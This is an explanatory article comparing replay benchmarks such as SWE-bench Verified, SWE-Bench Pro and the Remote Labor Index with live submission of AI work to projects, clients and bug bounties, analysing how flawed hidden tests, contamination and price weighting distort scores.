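# Scoring AI work against past real-world outcomes or by live submission

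## What is the difference between replaying a past outcome and submitting work live?

Researchers can measure an AI system's work against real events in two ways. In replay evaluation, they give the AI a task that people have already finished, then score its new work using the recorded outcome or a test derived from it. In live submission, they send the AI's work to someone who has a use for it (a software project, a paying client, a company that rewards reports of security flaws) and use the recipient's decision or payment as the score. Much of the evidence on both methods comes from open-source software, because open-source projects do their work in public and keep a record of it.

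### One issue, followed down both paths

Many of these projects use GitHub, a website that hosts code. Each has a repository there, which GitHub's glossary compares to a project folder containing all the files and their revision history. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository to report a bug, suggest an improvement or ask a question. Someone who wants to change the code opens a pull request (PR), a proposed change that the project can accept or reject. Merging a pull request means accepting it into the project's code. This requires push access, which is permission to write to the repository, according to GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request*. The people who have this access and look after the project are its maintainers.

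One example is issue #18212 in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints. The issue reports a bug in `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds whole numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. When p divides a exactly, x = 0 is one of the answers, but the function left it out. The person who reported the bug gave the example of the fifth roots of 17 × 17 modulo 17, for which the function does not return 0. A contributor wrote a fix, and SymPy merged it. This human-written change is the reference fix, which the benchmark literature calls the "gold patch".

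Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned 2,294 such episodes from 12 Python projects into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. OpenAI later had software engineers screen the tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which includes the SymPy issue. To replay a task, evaluators restore the repository to its state before the fix and give the AI that code and the text of the issue. They hold back the reference fix and the tests, which are small programs that run the code and check the result. The AI then writes a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change.

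Evaluators apply the patch and run hidden tests, so no one has to read the patch. Most of the important tests come from the pull request that contained the reference fix. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes two groups of tests: those that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass. If any test in either group fails, the issue counts as unresolved.

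The historical pull request for the SymPy issue addressed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the task description covers only the missing root. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues. An oracle is any procedure that decides whether work is correct. A false fail occurs when the oracle rejects good work, as in this case, and a false pass occurs when it accepts bad work.

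Now suppose the issue were still open today. The AI, or whoever operates it, copies the current repository, edits the code and opens a pull request. Automated checks such as tests and builds can run on the change, as GitHub's *About pull requests* explains. A reviewer can then leave a general comment, approve the change or request changes, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. If the reviewer requests changes, the author can revise the patch and try again, whereas the replay normally scores a single finished patch. A maintainer may eventually merge the pull request or close it unmerged, or it may stay open because nobody acts on it. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) studied 8,106 bug-fix pull requests from five coding agents and found that many were merged, but a substantial fraction were closed without merging or still open.

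SymPy's maintainers might merge a patch that repaired only the missing root and leave the other two problems for later, or they might insist on the broader repair that the human contributor wrote. In a replay, the hidden tests always reject the narrow patch. In a live submission, the result depends on the gatekeeper, the person or body that decides it.

### Bounties and freelance jobs

Security research can also be submitted to a gatekeeper through a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays outsiders for valid reports of security flaws. The US standards institute's glossary entry, NIST's *bug bounty*, covers software errors, flaws or faults that could allow an attack. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), offers a platform where government agencies can run their own bounties. An agency decides how many systems the researchers will test and how much money is in the pool. The programme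 then triages incoming reports, checking their impact and sorting them by severity from P1 to P5, and pays the researchers. An evaluator who submits AI-written reports to a bounty uses the triager's verdict and any payout as the score.

On the freelance marketplace Upwork, a completed payout on a fixed-price contract can mean that the client checked the work and liked it, or that the client never looked at it. The client must put up the money before the work begins, according to Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work*. Once the freelancer submits the work, the client has 14 days to accept it or request changes, and after that the payment goes out automatically, according to Upwork's *Review and pay for fixed-price contracts and milestones*.

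Old freelance jobs can also be replayed. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark, SWE-Lancer, that reuses freelance software projects that clients had paid for.

### Why evaluators want real outcomes

A grader weaker than the system it scores will make mistakes about that system's work, and those mistakes become part of the score. This is the drawback of having an expert, an automatic test or another AI mark the work, though it would be simpler. Jimenez and colleagues opened their 2023 paper by saying that language models had outpaced people's ability to evaluate them. The best model they tested resolved 1.96% of the tasks, and at that level a few faulty tests hardly change the overall result.

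They matter much more near the top of the scale. By early 2026 the leading agent scored 78.80% on SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for the same tasks, and the agent's score fell to 62.20%. They concluded that about one in five of the "solved" patches from the top 30 agents were wrong and had passed only because the tests were weak. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) points out that the stronger tests also derive from the official fix, so they can require behaviour that the issue never asked for. Some of the 16.6-point drop may therefore be new grading error, and it is hard to say how much without a judge outside the tests.

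A merge or a payment is a decision by someone with a stake in the work. The maintainer will have to maintain the code, the client is spending money, and the company offering the bounty wants its security holes closed. The AI's benchmark score plays no part in their decisions. Nobody can seriously dispute afterwards whether the merge took place.

The link between the merge and the quality of the work is less certain. Maintainers can overlook bugs, and they also leave work unmerged for reasons other than its quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* links non-merges to workflow and timing as well as to failing tests and incomplete fixes.

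Replay evaluation also relies on a real decision, but one about someone else's work. SymPy's maintainers accepted the human contributor's fix and never read the AI's patch, so only the hidden tests connect their decision to that patch.

### Four criteria for comparing the designs

Contamination is the AI's exposure to the answer, whether in training or during the test. Replay is vulnerable to it from the start, because the reference fix has usually been public for years. Brand and Denain found that half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and OpenAI got its model GPT-5.2 to reproduce the exact fix for an issue in the web framework Django from a short snippet of the description. A live submission is much less vulnerable at first, because an open issue has no merged fix for the AI to have memorised, though somebody may have suggested one in the discussion.

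Counterfactual validity is how well a score matches what would have happened had the AI's own work been submitted. Replay has to infer this from a different person's success, which is unreliable. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that project maintainers judged they would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Live submission shows directly what one gatekeeper decided at the time, though another might have decided differently.

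A replay needs most of its human labour at the start. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. Anyone can now rerun the 500 that were kept and pay only for computing, though that can be expensive. Live submission needs no such preparation, but every attempt takes the time of whoever decides whether to accept the work, and that person may never have agreed to take part in an experiment.

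An evaluation is reproducible if somebody else can repeat it and get a comparable result. A replay is easy to repeat at first, because the code snapshot and the tests stay the same. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by September 2025, all scored on the same tasks. Results can still differ because the scaffold, the software around the model, also affects the score. Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools, while its developer had reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Live submissions are hard to repeat from the start, because a merge changes the project and usually closes the issue, so a second AI cannot face the same decision.

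### Designs between the two ends

An evaluator can mix the two designs, for example by keeping most of a replay but using a newer task or a human judge. Some designs go further and combine past outcomes with live decisions.

The smallest step is to replay more recent history. Jimenez and colleagues noted in 2023 that their method could supply new issues indefinitely, so evaluators could test a model on problems that arose after its training. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) does this by continually collecting new pull requests and evaluating each model only on those created after the model's published training cutoff. This removes much of the contamination, provided the published date is accurate. It doesn't improve counterfactual validity, because the original developers' tests still determine the score. The paper acknowledges that sparse tests can pass patches that would fail human review.

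UpBench uses people instead of tests to grade the AI's work. Yi and colleagues, who work at Upwork, took 322 past jobs from the marketplace, all with verified client payments. Expert freelancers broke each job into 5 to 20 criteria and marked the AI's work as passing or failing on each one. They could not see the original client's messages or the work the client had received. The original payment therefore shows that the job was worth money to someone, but the experts could at best estimate from the job post whether that client would have paid for the AI's version.

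METR's study comes closer still to live submission, because its judges were people who decide whether to accept changes to the same projects. METR recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests on GitHub, in private copies of the old repositories. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR asked them to review as they would in real life and to say whether they would accept the patch or request changes.

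METR treats this review as the "market test" for code but acknowledges that it falls short of a live submission. The automated checks that normally run on a pull request could not run on the old code, so METR told the reviewers that the patches had passed a set of tests. Because the issues were old, a reviewer might recognise the original fix among the submissions. The AI had one attempt and could not respond to feedback. METR also asked reviewers to overlook missing tests in the AI's patches, which made acceptance easier than it would be in practice.

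Maintainers in the study also had different motives from those reviewing live submissions. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, and any patch they accepted went only into a private copy. This arrangement may well produce more careful reviews than a busy project gets on an ordinary day. But a maintainer who accepts a patch in the study does not have to look after the code afterwards, and a real merge is informative largely because the maintainer takes on that burden.

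## How well do tests taken from the original fix judge a different fix?

A replay score is only as good as the hidden tests are at judging code their author never saw.

### How a merged pull request becomes a task

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from about 93,000 pull requests. They kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue, and changed at least one file with a word like "test" in its path, which suggested that the contributor had written tests for the change. About 11,400 met all three conditions.

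They then split each pull request in two. Changes to test files became the "test patch", and all other changes became the reference fix. The task description came from the issue and any comments posted before the contributor's first commit (a saved set of changes), because later comments might have revealed the solution.

Next, Jimenez and colleagues restored the project to its state before the fix, applied the test patch and recorded which tests passed. Then they added the reference fix and ran the same tests again. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second became the fail-to-pass tests, and tests that passed both times became the pass-to-pass tests. They dropped any pull request that had no fail-to-pass test or that they could not install and run, which left 2,294 tasks.

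To score an AI's patch, evaluators repeat the second run with that patch in place of the reference fix. A test missing from the results counts as a failure. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so whether the bug counts as fixed often depends on a single test.

### Why the tests are a narrow oracle

A contributor who writes a test for a pull request already knows what the new code looks like. The test has to fail on the old code and pass on the new code, which is enough for the project because the maintainers can also read and discuss the change. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) likewise says that these tests check one specific change and were never meant as a general standard for solving the problem.

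A benchmark uses the same test for a much harder task, separating every correct patch from every wrong one. The test will reject correct patches if it depends on incidental details of the reference fix that they don't share, and it can accept wrong patches if it leaves some of the behaviour unchecked.

OpenAI gives pylint-4551 as an example of a false fail. Pylint checks Python code for mistakes, and it comes with a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's structure. In the issue, a user reported that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that say what kind of value a variable holds, and asked for the diagram to show `a : String` for a variable with a string hint. The contributor who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`. The test file imports that function by name, but the issue never mentions it. If an AI solves the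 problem without creating a function called `get_annotation`, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file, so the patch fails even if it produces exactly the diagram the user wanted.

Jimenez and colleagues anticipated this and tried to remove every task whose tests crashed on a missing name before the fix, because the name is arbitrary and even a human developer could not guess it. But pylint-4551 got through that filter and the later three-expert screening for SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes an automatic system for building such benchmarks, calls these tasks "error2pass" and concludes from a case study that including them can make a model look less capable than it is.

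In OpenAI's other example, the SymPy task sympy-18199, the tests cover three issues but the description covers only the missing root. The contributor also wrote in the notes that `nthroot_mod` "now supports composite moduli" (divisors that are not prime), but the description doesn't mention composite numbers. Jimenez and colleagues' procedure joins the text of all the issues that a pull request resolves, so the description should have included the other two.

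Adding the two missing issues would easily repair the SymPy task. The pylint task is more awkward to repair, because adding the name `get_annotation` to the description would make the tests passable but would also give the AI part of the contributor's design.

Some failures on strict-looking tests are fair. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) ran seven models on 300 tasks in five programming languages and examined the failures. Some tests seemed to allow only a narrow set of implementations, but the failures were often legitimate because the models' changes had broken existing features, as pass-to-pass tests showed. The pass rate alone does not distinguish these cases from pylint-4551, so someone has to examine the task.

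### How many tasks are flawed

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, as with pylint. In 18.8%, they checked functionality that the description left out, as with SymPy. Another 5.1% had other problems.

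The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. Tasks with unfair tests are especially likely to end up in that group, so the figure can't be used as an error rate for the whole benchmark. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, which is already 16.4% of the full 500, and the engineers did not check the other 362. Those may include many tasks with the opposite defect, where the tests are so weak that o3 passed with a wrong patch, and an audit of failures is unlikely to find them.

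Even 16.4% is well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Brand and Denain estimated for the benchmark in June 2025. They looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved, judged 14 invalid and extrapolated to the whole benchmark. They said they had been deliberately strict. OpenAI's larger panel may have found defects that were missed in a quicker check, or been readier to call a task flawed.

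After the February audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and the changes are usually larger. Each task comes with a human-written problem statement, a list of requirements and a description of any new interfaces, such as the names of functions that the tests will call. In principle, this should prevent cases like pylint-4551.

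The pass rate of frontier models on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running code in the repository, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of all tasks). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

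This figure is a better guide to the whole benchmark than the 59.4% is to SWE-bench Verified, because the filter was not limited to tasks that one model kept failing. But the engineers saw only what the filter had flagged, so the count leaves out any defects the filter missed. The two reviews disagreed most about tests with low coverage, which let incomplete patches through, a defect that pass rates do not reveal. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% in the agents' review.

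### Patches that pass and are wrong

Researchers noticed early that some patches passed the tests but were not correct. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined the passing patches of an early GPT-4 agent on SWE-bench Verified. They judged 12.5% of these patches incorrect and another 9.8% incomplete.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, checked 877 passing patches from three coding tools more systematically. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so they began by running the project's other existing tests. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches failed at least one of these tests, which lowered the tools' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points. One patch for Django changed how the framework encoded some session data, and an existing function could no longer decode the result.

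Wang and colleagues built a program called PatchDiff to find errors that no existing test covers. It uses a language model to write tests that pass with the reference fix and fail with the AI's patch, or the reverse. It found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference fix.

One of these patches was for a SymPy bug. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with whole-number coordinates raised an error because SymPy's check for imaginary numbers wrongly flagged them. The reference fix corrected the check, while the AI tool's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. The AI tool's patch removed the false error and passed the hidden tests, but it also let SymPy accept a point whose coordinates really were imaginary.

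But a patch that differs from the reference fix isn't always wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and found that 22 were wrong and 4 were right. They could not judge the other 51 because neither the issue nor the repository settled what the correct behaviour was. One of these 51 fixed a crash when users saved a figure in Matplotlib, a plotting library. With that patch, the figure had no canvas (the object it is drawn on) after it was reloaded. The reference fix kept the canvas available, but the issue described only the crash.

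Wang and colleagues estimated that 11.0% of passing patches are incorrect, counting only those that were clearly wrong. These patches inflate the tools' scores by 6.4 points on average (their abstract says 6.2). If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from vague issues, and more tests would not narrow it unless somebody first decided what the software should do.

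Yu and colleagues looked much harder for weak tests. Their system first writes tests for the lines of code that the reference fix affects. A language model then produces mutants, which are altered versions of the reference fix that still pass the tests but contain a subtle fault, and the system writes more tests to catch them. The added tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, which is the source of the one-in-five figure.

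One of the tasks concerned how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The reference fix converts the password to text first, because the Python function that starts the program accepts only text. The original test uses only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, though they would fail with a numeric password. That looks like a real bug, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so one could reasonably argue that the task didn't cover them.

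Yu and colleagues tried to avoid imposing the reference fix's arbitrary choices. Their system loosens any test that looks too specific, and three language models vote on whether each mutant is equivalent to the reference fix. Even so, some of the rejected patches were probably good. *Probe to Generate* (2026) has a clearer example of a test that checks too little. In a Django task, the developers' test checks only the output of `escape()`. The fix also required a change to `urlize()`, which depends on `escape()`, but a patch without that change still passed.

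### What the errors do to a score

A false fail lowers the score and a false pass raises it. The combined effect is:

observed pass rate = true rate × share of good patches passed + (1 − true rate) × share of bad patches passed

Suppose the tests pass 90% of good patches and 20% of bad ones. A system that writes a good patch for 60% of tasks will score 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%, and one that does so for 70% of tasks will score 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%. Both scores are close to the truth because the good patches that fail nearly offset the bad ones that pass, but a real gap of 10 points has shrunk to 7. In general, the measured gap is the real gap multiplied by the difference between the two pass rates, here 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Scores can range only from 20%, for a system that never writes a good patch, to 90%, for a system that always does.

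So an accurate-looking score does not mean the tests are good. A fall in scores after someone strengthens the tests is also hard to interpret. Suppose the new tests pass only 5% of bad patches, but also pass fewer good ones, 80% instead of 90%. The system with a true rate of 60% now scores 50%, a drop of 12 points, though its old score of 62% was only 2 points too high.

The studies report the share of passing patches that are bad. The share of bad patches that pass is a different number, but it can be estimated from the studies' figures by assuming that every failed patch was bad. In Wang and colleagues' study, the three tools passed 58.5% of tasks on average, including about 6.4 points of wrong patches. Adding the 41.5% that failed gives 47.9 points of bad patches, so the tests passed about 13% of them. The top agent in Yu and colleagues' study lost 16.6 points under the stronger tests,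 and the same calculation gives 16.6 out of 37.8 points, or 44%. The 20% in the example falls within this range, but the range is very wide.

This share also changes as models improve. In 2023, the best model resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks, so the tests can't have passed more than about 2% of its bad patches. Most bad patches at the time were far from a solution, and fewer than half of that model's patches could even be applied to the code. A stronger model's mistakes are more often near misses, like skipping the check for imaginary numbers. Near misses are far more likely to pass a single fail-to-pass test, so tests that were adequate in 2023 can be inadequate for stronger models.

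The calculation so far assumes that the tests have the same error rates for every system. If the error rates differ, the systems' ranking can change as well as the gap between their scores. Suppose one system has a true rate of 60% and tends to make plausible mistakes, so the tests pass 40% of its bad patches. Another has a true rate of 65%, but the tests pass only 10% of its bad patches. If the tests pass 90% of good patches from both, the weaker system will score 70% and the stronger one 62%.

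There are signs of this in practice. In Wang and colleagues' study, LearnByInteract led OpenHands by 7.2 points but had more patches that behaved differently from the reference fix. Excluding those patches cut the lead to 2.2 points, though excluding them all is harsh, since many may have been fine. Under Yu and colleagues' tests, the leading agent on SWE-bench Verified fell to fifth place. *UTBoost* (2025) made a much lighter revision, adding some tests and correcting the program that reads the test results, and still changed 24.4% of the rankings on SWE-bench Verified.

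Running a system more times doesn't remove these errors, because they come from the tests for particular tasks. A model that names its function differently from the original fix will fail pylint-4551 on every attempt.

### Do better-written tasks cure the problem?

SWE-Bench Pro was already an attempt to write better tasks, but about 30% of them turned out to be broken, perhaps because the specifications were not careful enough. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) test this explanation well in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, where they reviewed all 731 tasks and put far more work into repairing them.

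After two earlier rounds of repairs, the tasks were audited in two ways. In the first, an AI agent compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference fix, and a person reviewed the problems it reported. In the second, four combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, and an AI judge decided whether each failure was the fault of the model or the task. Together the audits flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours deciding whether the reported defects were real and what to do about them.

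When a hidden test checked something that the instruction left out, the engineers normally added it to the instruction. They did not change tests to match instructions. If the tests themselves were faulty, they usually removed the task. For each repaired instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the new text alone. The repair went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

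A final review then made small changes to hundreds of other tasks. By the end, Dan and colleagues had repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, which left 642. They classified each of the 480 by its main defect:

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faulty grading setup or software environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instruction leaves out | 119 | 22 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
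| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but more than half of them mainly needed changes to the grading setup rather than to their tests or instructions. In some projects, the grading script ran the entire repository's tests, which could run out of memory or time. Without the grading-setup and miscellaneous categories, 212 tasks remain, or 29% of the original 731. That is very close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two teams classified defects differently and the match may be partly luck.

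The repairs dealt well with false fails. One task asked for a scanner to list the applications installed on a Mac. If the scanner could not read an application's name, it had to report "Sample" for a folder called "Sample.app" to pass the hidden test. The instruction did not include this requirement, and two of the AI configurations reported "Sample.app". After the engineers added it, systems began to pass. Dan and colleagues followed up 27 repaired instructions. For 18 of these, no configuration had passed the original task, and all the frontier systems now pass 15 of those 18.

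On the finished benchmark the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in the company's coding tool Claude Code, resolved 99.4% of the tasks, failing only four. The weakest of the 11 systems scored 87.2%. These scores can't be compared directly with the 80.3% on the old version, because Dan and colleagues removed 89 tasks and tested newer models. They also used Opus 5's failures to find defects, which could favour it slightly, although engineers had to confirm each defect. Even so, a 99.4% score would be nearly impossible if many correct patches were still failing.

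Dan and colleagues provide much less evidence about false passes. They define a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. They confirmed that the reference fix passes in all 642 tasks and that an empty patch fails in all of them. The second engineers' solutions showed that independent work could pass the repaired tasks. None of these checks involved a plausible but wrong patch. The AI audit checked for untested behaviour, but only by reading the files, and the failure audit covered only patches that had failed.

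When the engineers found weak tests, they removed 33 tasks and strengthened the tests for only one other, by adding a single check. In one of the removed tasks, the tests covered only the error handling of a new cache, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

There are probably more weak tests among the 642. Yu and colleagues also tried their system on 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro and strengthened the tests for about half of them, a similar proportion to SWE-bench Verified. Their standard is much stricter than an engineer's judgement that the tests have a serious gap, so half is not an estimate of how many tasks Dan and colleagues should have removed. But 34 out of 731 is so far below half that the stricter standard probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

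The formula implies that a system can get a near-perfect score even if many of its patches are bad. If the tests passed every good patch and 97% of the bad ones, a system that wrote good patches for only 80% of the tasks would still score 99.4%. Such a high pass rate for bad patches is plausible because once a system has learned to satisfy nearly everything the tests check, most of its remaining mistakes will be in behaviour they don't check.

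The repaired instructions also change what the benchmark measures. Bug reports rarely specify every value, name and special case, so the original contributor had to work many of these out or discuss them with the maintainers. The V2 instructions include more of these details, taken from the solution that contributor happened to choose. This makes the grading fairer, but the AI no longer has to decide how the software should behave where the issue leaves this open, which is part of submitting a fix to a real project.

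## What does a score in historical dollars measure?

Every SWE-bench task counts the same, whether the original fix took ten minutes or two weeks. If clients paid for the past work, an evaluator can weight each task by its price instead. OpenAI did this in 2025 with SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of more than 1,400 software tasks from Upwork, worth about $1 million in total.

SWE-Lancer has two kinds of task. In the coding tasks, end-to-end tests check the code the agent writes. These tests operate the whole application much as a user would, for example by opening a page and clicking a button, and then check what happens. They don't depend on function names inside the code, so they avoid the problem with pylint-4551. They can still miss faults in parts of the application that they never reach.

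In the management tasks, the agent reads competing proposals for a job and picks one, and its answer is correct if it matches the original manager's choice. Because the answer key is one person's decision, an agent that picks a different proposal earns nothing, even if that proposal would have worked equally well. Guessing also earns more than it does in coding, since a random pick among four proposals would collect the payout a quarter of the time.

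### How prices change a score

A pass rate is the number of tasks passed divided by the number attempted. A dollar score adds up what clients originally paid for the tasks that the agent passed:

dollar score = sum of (historical payout × 1 if the agent passed, or × 0 if it failed)

Suppose a benchmark has 95 tasks that paid $200 each and 5 that paid $10,000 each, for a total of $69,000. An agent that passes 90 of the small tasks and none of the large ones has a pass rate of 90%, but it collects only $18,000, or 26% of the money. Another agent that passes only the 5 large tasks has a pass rate of 5% and collects $50,000, or 72%.

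The two measures are related by a simple formula:

share of the money = pass rate × (average price of passed tasks ÷ average price of all tasks)

For the first agent, this is 90% × ($200 ÷ $690), which gives the same 26%. The two measures match only if the average cost of the tasks an agent passes is close to the average cost of all tasks in the set.

Dollar scores are also noisier than pass rates. Each large task in the example is worth 14.5% of the total, so one faulty test can move the dollar score by 14.5 points but the pass rate by only one. The standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, the square of the summed prices divided by the sum of the squared prices, gives about 9 here. The dollar score is therefore roughly as precise as a pass rate based on 9 tasks, although the agent attempted 100. Benchmarks that add up past bug bounty awards have the same problem when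 a few awards are very large.

### Paid work with human graders

Tests can check software but are little use for a logo or a floor plan. Two other benchmarks draw on many kinds of paid freelance work and have people grade the results.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. The researchers started with the 64 categories Upwork uses to classify jobs and dropped those that needed physical labour, took a long time to show results (such as search-engine optimisation) or were hard to judge in a web viewer (such as back-end programming). For each of the remaining 43, they posted a job advertisement and hired freelancers to supply examples of their past work.

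The 358 freelancers sold Mazeika and colleagues 550 old projects, for $41 each on average. The researchers added some work they found online or commissioned, and after several rounds of checks they kept 240 projects from 23 categories. Each project has a brief, any input files, the human's finished work, and the hours and price the human reported. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that this selection leans towards multimedia work because graders had to be able to see or hear the result.

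Three graders compare the AI's work with the human's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. It must satisfy the brief at least as well as the human's, which may be a stricter standard than a real client would apply. The procedure doesn't account for clients who would accept rougher work for half the price.

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly all the work failed. Two graders who each passed 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every deliverable that the graders passed, which is a better safeguard. They expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

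Yi and colleagues chose simpler jobs for UpBench, taking only fixed-price contracts with a single milestone and clear requirements. The freelancers who wrote the grading criteria had to make each one checkable within a minute or two and avoid subjective terms such as "professional". A job counts as complete only if the AI's work meets every criterion the freelancers labelled critical or important.

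Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed criteria of this kind and often found them insufficient, especially for design, because work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their own criteria miss qualities such as taste, polish and communication. They did not measure how often graders agree, so the size of the grading error in UpBench is unknown.

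The same models scored very differently on the two benchmarks in late 2025. GPT-5 completed 19.6% of the UpBench jobs on its first attempt but 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19.9% and 0.8%, respectively. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the best UpBench score, 39.8%. The agents had different tools in the two studies, so the jobs and the grading don't account for the whole gap. Still, the measured share of paid freelance work that AI can do depends a great deal on which work the researchers choose.

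Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. The best agent at launch, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that by 10 November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

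Some of this rise comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham write that agents in the first round had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July the Center for AI Safety was giving them up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the work before submission. But the models tested in July all had this setup and still ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%, so the choice of model also matters a lot. (Fable 5 had a larger budget, which may have helped it.)

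The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the graders with an AI judge, which it calibrated on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human graders passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic images of it. It made a good-looking image with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at using 3D software.

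### Dollars and pass rates on the same projects

Mazeika and colleagues also reported "dollars earned", which they calculate in the same way as the score in the worked example. Completing all the projects would give $143,991. The results at launch were:

| Agent | Projects completed | "Dollars earned" | Share of the money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
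| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Each of the six agents' share of the money was less than half its share of the projects, because the projects they completed were cheaper than average. The ranking also changes, since Grok 4 tied for second on projects but falls behind GPT-5 on dollars. Mazeika and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with a graphical interface instead of a command line, and there it completed about two projects compared with Grok 4's five, yet both "earned" exactly $858.

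The agents succeeded too rarely for this to show that GPT-5 was the more valuable worker. The median project cost $200, but the most expensive ones cost over $10,000, so succeeding on one of those would have earned any of these agents about 7% of the total money and put it far ahead.

The main ranking uses the share of projects completed. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% means that it completed about 99 projects, but its dollar score could vary widely depending on which projects those were. Ninety-nine projects would be worth about $20,000, or 14% of the total, at the median price and about $59,000, or 41%, at the average price.

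### Why weight tasks by price?

Weighting every task equally is also a choice, and it is hard to defend when one job is a small correction and another is a month's work. Prices at least come from people who were spending their own money. They also predate the test, so the benchmark's designers can't adjust them to favour a particular model, though they do choose which jobs to include. Scale AI chose freelance work because each project has a clear brief, a price and a deliverable.

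A dollar figure also makes sense to people outside the field. Someone who has never heard of a hidden test can understand that clients paid $69,000 for a set of jobs and that the agent could do $18,000 worth of them. They would also learn that the agent failed all the expensive jobs, which the 90% pass rate doesn't show.

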